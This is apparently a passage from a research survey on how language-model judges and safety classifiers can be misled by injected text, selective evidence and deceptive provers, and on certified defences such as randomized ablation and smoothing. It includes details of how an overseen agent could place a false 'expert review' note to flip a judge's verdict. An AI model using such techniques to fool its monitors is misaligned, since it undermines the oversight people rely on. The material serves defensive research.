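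Some verdicts change without any attack. When Li and colleagues sent the same input again, the chat models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts, and Jev changed at most 1%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested a judge with its randomness setting at zero and found that two runs on identical input disagreed 6.4% of the time. If 5% of a chat model's verdicts change during an attack, the attack may therefore have had no effect.

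The amount of added text is a poor guide to the danger, since a single well-chosen sentence was far more effective than long passages of harmless text. When Li and colleagues buried harmful requests in up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, at most 5% of the blocked requests got through. They caution that this test may have missed the cases closest to the judges' decision boundary.

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to a sparse attack on a judge, because its attacker searches within a set budget. The attacker may attach up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, labelled as coming from an outsider, and may query the judge up to 100 times per case. A separate model rejects any comment that states a new fact about the case, so the comments can only reinterpret the existing record and the right answer cannot change.

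This was enough to flip 75 of the 216 cases that Jev had decided correctly, or 34.7%. Across all 300 cases, Jev's accuracy fell from 72% to 47% under attack. On five other models of the same type, the attack flipped 47% to 67% of the correct decisions tested. It worked best on questions about long stories, where it flipped 44 of 67 correct decisions, compared with 20 of 91 on yes-or-no questions about short passages. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model to write the comments for a subset of 59 cases, the share flipped by comments that passed an independent check rose from 34% to 58%.

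The table collects these results. Each percentage refers to verdicts that the judge got right before the attack.

| Study | Judge | Added text | Correct verdicts attacked | Flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Dedicated classifier | Any of four fixed additions | about 263 | 3.4 |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | Any of four fixed additions | 175 | 57 |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | Any of four fixed additions | 47 | 83 |
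| Gao | Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | Any of four fixed additions | 16 | 100 |
| Gao | Dedicated classifier | 20 tokens optimized with access to its weights | 30 | 70 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 (classifier), phishing | One sentence | 52 | 62 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra (chat model), harmful requests | One sentence | 79 | 56 |
| Li and colleagues | Jev, harmful requests | One sentence | 79 | 9 |
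| Wang and colleagues | Jev, questions about texts | Up to ten comments | 216 | 34.7 |

Al Masoud and colleagues, who reviewed 45 studies on the security of language-model judges, also found significant vulnerabilities.

A single sentence can mislead even a judge that can check the facts itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an AI agent had left behind. They added one sentence claiming that an expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

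In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then gave it up to agree with the note. These judges had already found decisive evidence that the note was wrong, so they should not have deferred to it, though some deference to a real expert would be reasonable.

The 40% figure probably overstates what an agent under oversight could achieve. The note had its full effect when it was placed in the judge's instructions or in a message at the end, but only about half that effect in the middle of the agent's log, where the agent can write. The agent would also want the judge to accept bad work, and on four of the five datasets this was harder than making it reject good work.

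### True facts that prove little

A 2026 experiment with fictional worlds tested judges that could check only a few facts. The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, and then created 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The test worked as follows:

1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. One defended the right answer and the other the wrong one.
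2. The judge read the debate but not the description. It was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.
3. The judge could pick a limited number of statements from the debate and ask another model, the oracle, whether the description supported them.
4. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed", and the judge chose a winner.

The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, in per cent.

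| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | not tested |

Both judges did worse with two fact checks than with none, each giving the wrong verdict in 24 more of the 318 debates. Twenty checks seem to remove the problem for the 70B judge, which made no errors, but that test covered only 39 debates. If its error rate had stayed at 5.3%, it would still have had about a one in eight chance of making no errors.

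The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without oracle checks but wrongly with them. In about 80% of these debates for the 8B judge, and about 40% for the 70B judge, the judge had asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a sign that the debater was right about the main question.

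Such a confirmation is very weak evidence, because a competent liar says many true things. Suppose 90% of the honest debater's factual statements are true and 80% of the dishonest debater's are. If a judge has no idea who is honest and the oracle confirms one statement, the judge's probability that the speaker is honest should rise only from 50% to 53%. A judge that treats the confirmation as a victory for that speaker will do worse than one that weighs all six speeches without any oracle checks.

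The oracle caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle answered "no", which made a largely true statement by the honest debater look false. Such an answer has the same effect as an altered feature, even though no adversary altered anything. A better oracle might prevent these errors, so only the remaining ones support premise 1a, that selected true features mislead judges. The judge chose which facts to check here. An adversary that could choose which of its statements the oracle confirmed might do more damage.

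### Selective quotation and missing evidence

A consultant that quotes from a long document the judge cannot read is closer to the pixel games. Experiments between 2022 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate could beat consultancy when the judge could not see the passage, because the debaters brought out evidence from it, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that when people judged a single consultant, many of their errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

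*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses a similar set-up for fact-checking. A consultant must argue that a claim is true or false, and may quote sources to a judge with limited access to evidence. In all these set-ups the quotations come with arguments, so either could cause a wrong verdict.

Judges can protect themselves from one-sided evidence by declining to take a side, as Arthur does with "Don't know". Language models seem to avoid doing this. *Cherry-pick Override* tested judges on 285 real claims, 150 of them with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and on 250 claims for which researchers had combined supporting and refuting sources. The judges could answer "conflicting" but often picked a side. They avoided the answer "insufficient" at a comparable rate, so they may tend to avoid any verdict that takes neither side, whatever the evidence.

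Altered evidence harms language-model fact-checkers more than missing evidence does. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), misleading edits reduced a Llama model's accuracy on German claims from 70.5% to 30.5%, and heavier edits reduced it to 24.2%. Dropping evidence or mixing in unrelated material did less harm. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave seven models fabricated evidence for false claims, and the models lost between 44% and 83% of their original accuracy.

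These comparisons may understate the danger of chosen evidence, because dropping documents is milder than keeping only those that favour a wrong answer, and because the models may already know the answers. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed, apparently relying on what they learned in training. That is some evidence against premise 2, which holds that a weak judge decides on few features. But knowledge from training doesn't protect a judge on questions it doesn't cover, such as what an agent did this morning.

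### A false answer with a stronger defender

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a weaker model accepts wrong answers from a stronger one that is trying to deceive it. They used a protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). A prover gives an answer and three to five claims supporting it. A verifier, acting as the judge, then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The exchange lasts up to 12 rounds.

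Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Sonnet received the right answer to each question and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer on 12 questions (6.1%). When the instructions also mentioned that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer on 18 (9.1%). The difference could be due to chance.

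Haiku was less likely to accept these lies than Sonnet's honest mistakes. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, 47 of its first answers were wrong, and Haiku accepted 7 of them (14.9%) unchanged. This is probably because honest mistakes occur on the hardest questions, where Haiku is also least able to find the error, whereas the deceptive prover lied about easy questions too. A judge that rejects many correct answers will also reject more wrong ones, and Haiku was strict in general, accepting only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers.

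On harder questions, the same verifier was no longer useful. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of the right ones. Sonnet was not trying to deceive it. Sedoc and colleagues attribute such failures to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge. The 6% to 9% from GPQA Diamond may therefore not hold for questions beyond the judge's ability, which oversight by weak judges most needs to cover.

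Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a one-sided defence of an answer makes judges more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong, though a capable critic can counteract this. But adding an opponent does not always help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

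### How close these tests come to L0 attacks

The sparse attacks on images fixed r and searched for the worst alteration within that limit. Most tests of language-model judges do neither. They use a handful of inputs that a researcher wrote in advance, so they measure how susceptible a judge is to those inputs, and a search might find others that mislead it much more.

Gao's results show how large the difference can be. The four fixed additions flipped 3.4% of the dedicated classifier's correct verdicts. An attack that used the classifier's weights to optimize 20 added tokens flipped 21 of 30, even though Gao had picked cases in which the classifier was confident. The search was short, so a longer one might have flipped some of the other nine. Anyone who had tested this classifier only with fixed wording would have thought it robust, much like the image networks that resisted weak attacks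 and failed against stronger ones. (Neither result applies to detectors that come with a certificate.)

A search can also be too weak to find the worst input. Li and colleagues' automated search got 11 of 50 harmful requests (22%) past GPT-6 Astra, whereas their best fixed sentence had succeeded on 56% of the full set.

The attack by Wang and colleagues has a budget and uses a search, but its inputs are not always small. The limit of ten 400-character comments allows 4,000 characters, far more than the short film reviews in one of their three datasets contain. The attack removes every comment that isn't needed for a flip, so successful inputs are often shorter than the limit. The deceptive prover had a limit of 12 rounds but made only one attempt per question, and it did not search for the wrong answer or the argument that Haiku was most likely to accept.

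Premise 1 has fairly good support for language-model judges, since short additions flip many correct verdicts even without an exhaustive search. Premise 1a has much weaker support. In the fictional-worlds experiment, true facts raised the error rate by a few percentage points, but part of that increase came from a faulty oracle, and no adversary searched for the most misleading facts.

### When the scorer is wrong

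An attack's reported success rate also depends on the judge. Gao's 596 responses came from attempts to make models produce harmful text, and people judged 45% of them harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply that the dedicated classifier would judge 53% of the same responses harmful, while the three chat models would judge 36%, 8% and 3% harmful.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a scorer's false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced sample of them, other safety judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that generated many candidates per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

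People labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, so the judges may do much better on ordinary responses than these results suggest. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the flagged responses were really harmful. Its count is 1,437 of 6,642, which is 22%, but it gives the share as 78%, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

Scoring errors can distort the measured success rates of attacks on judges in the same way. An attack that adds new facts may change the right answer, and the judge should then change its verdict. Wang and colleagues reran an earlier attack that allows new facts and found that it changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 34.7% for their own attack. After they excluded every success in which the added text broke their rules, mostly by stating a new fact, the earlier attack's rate fell to 10.9% and theirs to 30.1%.

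## A certificate against a few altered features

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate also rules out attacks nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation method gives such certificates for L0 alterations, which change a limited number of features.

### Why a vote over random views is hard to change

The method starts with a base classifier that names a class after seeing k of the d features. The verdict comes from repeated draws:

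1. Pick k of the d features at random, with every set of k equally likely, and hide the others.
2. Run the base classifier on the visible features and count its answer as one vote.
3. Repeat this many times. The class with the most votes is the verdict.

Suppose an adversary alters r features before the draws. A draw that contains none of them looks exactly as it would have looked without the attack, so the base classifier treats it in the same way. Let C(d, k) be the number of ways to pick k features from d. Of these draws, C(d − r, k) avoid every altered feature, so the adversary can influence only this share of them:

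Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The attack can change a class's share of the vote by at most Δ, so a class with share p before the attack has at least p − Δ after it. If p is greater than 1/2 + Δ, the class keeps its majority whatever the adversary does.

The argument assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so the classifier may be a small network or a large language model. The calculation of Δ already allows for the possibility that a single altered feature fools the classifier on every draw that includes that feature.

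### The 36 cells again

The table applies the formula to the 36-cell image with 4 visible cells, which has 58,905 possible draws.

| Altered cells (r) | Draws that include an altered cell | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,545 | 0.111 | above 61.1% |
| 2 | 12,529 | 0.213 | above 71.3% |
| 3 | 17,985 | 0.305 | above 80.5% |
| 4 | 22,945 | 0.390 | above 89.0% |
| 5 | 27,440 | 0.466 | above 96.6% |
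| 6 | 31,500 | 0.535 | impossible |

A 90% vote certifies the verdict against 4 altered cells, a 65% vote against 1, and a 60% vote against none. These certificates are exact because a computer can run the base classifier on all 58,905 masks. With a 90% vote, the classifier returns the verdict on about 53,015 masks. Altering 4 cells affects 22,945 masks, and even if the classifier stops returning the verdict on all of them, 30,070 remain, which is still a majority. Even a unanimous vote can't certify the verdict against 6 altered cells, because most masks then include an altered cell.

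With more than two classes, a verdict can survive without an absolute majority. It is enough that the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than 2Δ, since the attack can at worst take Δ from one and give Δ to the other. In the earlier example of a handwritten 4, the judge gave 60% to "4" and 15% to "9" on average over all masks. If no other digit had more than 15%, the lead of 45 points certifies 2 cells, because 2Δ is 42.5 points for r = 2. (The bound works for averaged confidences as well as for votes.)

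The certificate can cover far fewer alterations than the judge can withstand. Suppose the majority judge from the first section is given an image with 24 cells for A and 12 for B. If it sees 4 random cells at a time and ties go to A, it answers A on 90.2% of draws, which certifies the verdict against 4 altered cells. An adversary would have to alter 11 to change it. The gap arises because the certificate treats every draw containing an altered cell as one that could flip, while this judge changes its answer only on draws that were already close. The tie rule also favors A. If the 24 cells point to B instead, B wins only 59.3% of draws, which is too few to certify the verdict against even one altered cell, and two alterations are enough to change it.

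### The same judge with a different selector

The base classifier is the same kind of model as the frozen judge in the 36-cell game, which also learned from random masks.

Randomized ablation selects features at random, so a single odd mask out of 58,905 has almost no effect on the vote. A consultant, however, can choose that mask and show it to the judge. Δ describes random draws, so it does not bound the effect of a chosen mask.

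### When there are too many masks to count

Larger inputs have too many masks to enumerate. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 pixels from an MNIST image, so the true vote share has to be estimated from a sample. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies randomized smoothing to software that recognizes copies of images, sets out the standard procedure:

1. Draw a first sample and note which class gets the most votes.
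2. Draw a second, independent sample of N views and count the votes K for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the class's true vote share that is too high with probability at most α.
4. Use this bound in place of p when computing the certificate.

The second sample is necessary because the class that came first in the first sample may have done so partly by luck, in which case its vote share there would overstate its true probability. The usual lower bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. If all N votes agree, it simplifies to α^(1/N).

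The sample size can affect the certificate. Suppose the 36-cell judge gets 90 of 100 votes for a class, and α is 5%. The lower bound is then about 0.84, which certifies 3 cells. With 9,000 of 10,000 votes, the bound rises to about 0.895, which certifies 4.

Levine and Feizi used 1,000 draws to find the leading class and 10,000 to bound its share, also with α set to 5%. That is a fairly loose standard for a judge that handles many cases, since up to one input in 20 could get a bound that is too high. Sampling also makes the verdict uncertain, so their classifier abstains if the leading classes are too close to separate.

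The adversary must also be unable to predict which masks the judge will draw. If a judge always reused the same 100 masks, an adversary that knew them could alter the cells that appear in them most often. Exact enumeration avoids this problem because the adversary gains nothing from knowing that the judge will use every mask.

Sampling takes a lot of compute for large models. Voráček (2024) reports in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a certificate usually takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier per input. Voráček reduces this number by checking the votes as they come in and stopping once they settle whether the input is robust at the required radius. This requires confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often one checks them. Only inputs close to the threshold then need many runs.

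### How many pixels to show

Levine and Feizi tested several values of k on three image collections. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and the median certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as below zero. The last column, calculated from the formula for Δ, gives the largest radius that even a unanimous vote could certify.

| Image set | k | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
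|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (d = 784) | 20 | 90.3 | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7 | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8 | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 1,024) | 25 | 68.4 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3 | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2 | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet (d = 50,176) | 500 | 52.8 | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0 | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5 | 11 | 17 |

Raising k, the number of pixels shown, makes the base classifier more accurate but also makes a draw more likely to include an altered pixel. When k is a small part of the d pixels in the image, the largest possible radius is roughly 0.69 × d/k, so doubling k halves it. But if k is very small, the base classifier has too few pixels to produce large majorities, so the median radius is highest at an intermediate k.

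On ImageNet, the median is low mainly because the classifier gets many images wrong. Among the 61% of images it classified correctly with k = 1,000, the median certified radius was 33, one short of the maximum. For half of these images, the base classifier therefore predicted the right class on more than 98% of views, although each view showed only 2% of the pixels.

These certificates were the strongest of their time against sparse attacks, but they reduced accuracy. An ordinary network classified 99.1% of MNIST images correctly, 2.4 points more than the certified one. Unsmoothed networks reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, about 15 points more than the smoothed versions with the best median radius. This matters for premise 1, that classifiers fail when an adversary alters a few features. A defender can rule out such failures for 8 pixels on most images of simple digits with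 little loss of accuracy, but the loss is substantial on photographs. Even 16 pixels are only 0.03% of an ImageNet image.

Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, the base classifier was right on 99.3% of training views but only 74.1% of test views, even though it almost never saw the same view twice in training. A base classifier that generalized better would improve both the accuracy and the certificates.

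Levine and Feizi also tested the MNIST classifier with a black-box attack, which had to alter a median of 31 pixels before the classifier made an error or abstained, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The true median robustness is therefore probably between the certified figure of 8 pixels and 31. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, and this one was not adapted to a defence that votes over random views.

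### Hiding pixels works better than scrambling them

Other forms of randomized smoothing keep every pixel visible and add noise. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With one altered pixel, randomized ablation guaranteed a correct verdict on 74.6% of the images, compared with 18.8% for a method that replaces pixel values at random and 11.8% for Gaussian noise.

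With random replacement, the base classifier's input doesn't show which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi calculated the effect for inputs of ImageNet size, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. If about a tenth of the colour values are real, hiding the others leaves roughly 116,000 bits of information about the image, while replacing them with random values leaves about 51,000. How the base classifier represents a hidden pixel matters much less. When Levine and Feizi used the average grey instead of a separate symbol, the median radius on MNIST fell from 8 to 7, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

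### What later methods change

Jia and colleagues improved the certificate by estimating the vote shares of all classes together, which gives a better bound on the runner-up's share. On CIFAR-10 with five altered pixels, this raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct verdict from 61.0% to 63.6%. They also derived a slightly tighter formula, but it made a negligible difference in their tests.

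Their more important result is a proof that no formula using only the vote shares can do better. For any r above the certified value, some base classifier has the same vote shares but lets an attack on r features change the verdict or force a tie. The majority judge had a real robustness of 10 cells but a certificate of 4. By this theorem, closing such a gap requires information about how the base classifier responds to alterations.

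Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random draws with a fixed partition. They divide the features among T models so that no two models share a feature, so each altered feature can change at most one vote. Changing one vote from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the certified radius is half the lead, rounded down. If nine models each receive 4 of the 36 cells and vote 8 to 1, the lead is 7 and the certified radius is 3.

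This method, feature partition aggregation, needs no sampling, so its certificates hold with certainty, even if the adversary knows the partition. They also cover an adversary that alters the same features in the training data. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's example, an attacker who controls one sensor in a network can falsify one feature in every training and test case. Certification took 0.007 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation with 100,000 draws.

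A partition doesn't give a larger certificate for the same number of visible features. In the 36-cell example, a unanimous vote of nine models certifies 4 cells, while a unanimous vote over random masks certifies 5. Partitioning probably helps because each model always sees the same positions and can learn what they mean. In the experiments, each model saw about 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image or 13 of the 784 in an MNIST image. Spreading each model's pixels evenly over the image instead of picking them at random raised the share of certified images by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

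Hammoudeh and Lowd also added a run-off. After the first vote picks the two leading classes, every model votes again between those two, so models that first chose another class also count towards the result. The run-off raised the median certified radius from 9 to 12 on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, use a classifier that doesn't rely on voting. The classifier, Box-NN, stores labelled boxes, each of which specifies a permitted range for every pixel. The distance between an image and a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Altering one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so it narrows the gap between two distances by at most two. If the nearest box is 5 pixels away and the nearest box with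 a different label is 32 away, the gap is 27, so altering 13 pixels can't change the label.

The table compares these methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the figures for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation, using fewer visible pixels than in the original experiments.

| Method | MNIST: median radius | MNIST: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: median radius | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
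| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7 | 7 | 78.3 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1 | 10 | 64.7 |
| Partition with run-off, tuned for accuracy | 10 | 96.1 | 10 | 75.0 |
| Partition with run-off, tuned for radius | 12 | 87.2 | 13 | 62.4 |
| Box-NN | 13 | not reported | not tested | not tested |

The partition is the clearest improvement, because at the same median radius it is 3 points more accurate than ablation on MNIST and 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy falls quickly at larger radii. At 24 altered pixels, a larger partition guaranteed a correct verdict on 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The sTRADES network resisted all known 20-pixel attacks on just over half of the images, but with no guarantee.

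Box-NN has the largest median radius on MNIST, and its median on Fashion-MNIST is 22, compared with 16 for the original ablation method. However, it guarantees fewer images than other methods at small radii. Its advantage is so far limited to small greyscale images, and Pal and colleagues report that it becomes harder to train on more complicated ones, which a few axis-aligned boxes can't describe well.

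### Verifying a network without a vote

All these methods replace the ordinary classifier with one that is easier to certify. Exact verifiers instead analyse an existing network's weights and try to prove that altering up to r pixels cannot change its classification. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, so checking each set separately is impractical.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains a shortcut that many verifiers use. If a network withstands any change to a set of 50 pixels, it also withstands any change to five pixels within that set. The verifier therefore looks for large sets such that every group of r pixels lies within at least one of them, and splits up any set for which the proof fails.

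To prove such a case, the verifier passes a range of possible inputs through the network and calculates bounds on each neuron. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) made these bounds exact for linear functions by adding only the r largest effects that individual pixels can have. Used alone, the method could not prove robustness to even one altered pixel for any of the Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 images tested, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Adding it to the covering method made the hardest verification tasks about three times as fast on average.

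*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest verifier, can also start with partly specified attacks. For example, it might assume that one particular pixel is altered, along with up to four others anywhere in the image. A single proof then covers more than 15 billion sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, the verifier specifies a second pixel and tries again. Before it starts, it samples some cases to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest.

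Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks with 3 to 6 altered pixels, leaving out images with a known successful attack. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the remaining cases at 3 pixels, 98.8% at 4, 86.6% at 5 and 56.8% at 6. The best earlier verifier, the combination by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, verified 50.7% at 5 pixels under the same 30-minute limit per image.

For the nine MNIST networks tested at 5 pixels, the known attacks and the proofs together place the share of images that no attack can break between 64% and 71%. At 6 pixels, the range widens to 38–62%, mostly because more proofs run out of time.

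Exact verification preserves the network's accuracy and avoids sampling, but it doesn't yet scale. The largest network in the tests had about 35,000 neurons, and successful proofs for 3 altered pixels took 13 minutes on average on a server with four high-end graphics cards. Language-model judges are far larger. Voting is more realistic for them because it only requires running the model many times.

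### A stable verdict can still be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that a certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, and that people may mistake this for a guarantee that it is correct. A judge that accepts every answer is useless, yet it has a certificate for every r. The experiments above avoid this problem by counting only correct verdicts, but once a judge is deployed, it is usually unclear which of its verdicts are correct.

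Cullen and colleagues also object that an attacked input can have a certificate of its own. If an adversary took the image with 24 cells for A and altered 19 of them to point to B, the majority judge would answer B on 91.6% of the masks, which would certify that wrong answer against 4 further alterations. Someone who saw only the verdict and its certificate could not tell that the image had been attacked.

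This limitation applies only if the adversary exceeds the certified radius. If an input has a certified radius of 4 and the adversary altered at most 4 cells, the judge would have given the same verdict on the original. The verdict may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept this point for adversaries with a known limit.

Requiring a certificate also forces an adversary to alter more cells. Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 4 for A, and the user accepts only verdicts with a certified radius of at least 4. If the adversary altered 8 cells and got a certified B, undoing 4 of the changes would produce an image within 4 cells of both versions. The judge would have to return both A and B on that image, which is impossible, so the adversary has to alter at least 9 cells. For the majority judge, flipping the verdict takes 11 alterations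 without a certificate and 19 with one.

Another objection is that certificates can help attackers by revealing which alterations can't work. An attacker who knows that the radius is 4 can skip every attack on fewer than 5 cells. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This seems sensible when a judge scores another model during training, since that model doesn't need to know the radius. But the information only shortens the search for attacks that would have worked anyway.

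An L0 certificate also covers only changes to a limited number of features. A slight rotation alters most of a picture's pixels, so a certificate with a radius of 16 guarantees nothing about the rotated picture, even though a person would see the same object. An adversary can look for kinds of changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

Cullen and colleagues anticipate the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" invites complacency, so certificates may become "security theater". They support this mostly with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. Their warning about how developers present certificates is reasonable, but it is not a reason to leave a judge without one.

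The limit on r is the hardest condition to meet for judges of AI systems. The limit is plausible when the evidence comes from many independent sources and the overseen system controls only a few of them. If a judge reads 36 files and the system could have written to at most 4, a certified radius of 4 is useful. If the system wrote all 36, as when a model submits its own code or solution, no certificate for a few altered features applies.

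## Certificates for text judges and sets of documents

Randomized ablation needs only features that a program can hide individually, so it also works for judges that read text. The features can be single tokens or whole documents. A certificate that covers a few altered documents is usually more useful than one that covers a few altered tokens, because altering one token can change what a text means, and the verdict should then change too.

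### Hiding tokens at random

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety detectors, which decide whether a request is harmful. The smoothed detector makes many copies of the request and masks each token in each copy with probability β. It scores each copy from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and flags the request if the average score p reaches a threshold.

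Suppose an adversary replaces r tokens. A copy masks all r of them with probability β^r, which makes it identical to the copy without the attack. At worst, the score of every other copy falls from 1 to 0, so the average score is at least p − (1 − β^r). This is the counting argument behind ablation, with a random number of visible tokens instead of a fixed k.

For example, suppose p is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. With β = 0.8, the average is at least 0.8³ = 0.512 after three substitutions but could fall to 0.41 after a fourth, so the certificate covers three. With β = 0.9, it covers six, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

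However, β = 0.9 hides nine tokens in ten. A 20-token request then has two visible tokens on average, and the detector would have to recognize the harm in nearly every copy to keep p near 1. The digit images in the previous section remained recognizable with this much hidden because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, unlike the words of a short request.

### The worst case as a knapsack problem

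Chen and colleagues derive the bound more generally, as a knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with items that each have a weight and a value. The items are all the copies the noise can produce. A copy's weight is its probability when the noise starts from the original text, and its value is its probability when the noise starts from the altered text. We know only the total weight of the copies the detector flags, which is p. In the worst case, the detector flags the copies with the smallest total value, since that total is the average score after the attack.

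To find the worst-case detector, one packs the copies with the least value per unit of weight first. Masking produces only two kinds of copy. If a copy shows an original token at an altered position, the altered text can never produce it, so its value is zero. If a copy masks every altered position, both texts produce it equally often. The worst-case detector therefore flags all the copies that the attack eliminates. Any copies it leaves unflagged mask every altered position, and only copies of that kind would still help after the attack.

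With β = 0.8, r = 3 and p = 0.95, the eliminated copies have a total weight of 0.488. The worst-case detector flags all of them, along with surviving copies that have a total weight of 0.462. Its average after the attack is therefore 0.462, which matches the formula, so the five-point drop in p reduces the number of certified substitutions from three to two.

No one can prove a better bound from p alone, because the worst-case detector is possible and has the same average score. Jia and colleagues proved the equivalent for vote shares on images. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the packing can't split a copy and the bound may improve, but the computation can grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues didn't use this version in their experiments. They also suggest measuring the average score on several related texts, which would rule out some of the worst-case detectors.

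Replacing tokens at random can certify more than masking them. Under masking, a copy that shows the original token can't have come from the altered text. Under random replacement, either text could have produced any copy, so every copy the worst-case detector flags adds something to the altered text's average. With a three-token vocabulary, β = 0.5 and p = 0.9, one substitution could lower the average to 0.4 under masking but only to 0.8 under replacement. Chen and colleagues prove that replacement never certifies less than masking at the same p, β and threshold, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens.

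The advantage almost disappears for real vocabularies. With the 50,257 tokens used in the experiments, the average in this example could fall to 0.4000 under either method. Replacement also makes it harder to tell which tokens are genuine, so it may lower p, much as images with scrambled pixels were harder to classify than images with hidden pixels.

### A radius of about two tokens

Certificates are useful here because most of the deterministic defences that Chen and colleagues tested fell to nearly 0% robustness under a strong attack. Randomized defences were much more robust in the same tests, but their noise also obstructs an attacker's search, so that result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

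The certificate experiments used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and four language models prompted to act as detectors. A separate language model first tried to restore each noisy copy of a request, and the detector read the restored text. The table shows the average certified radius with β = 0.1.

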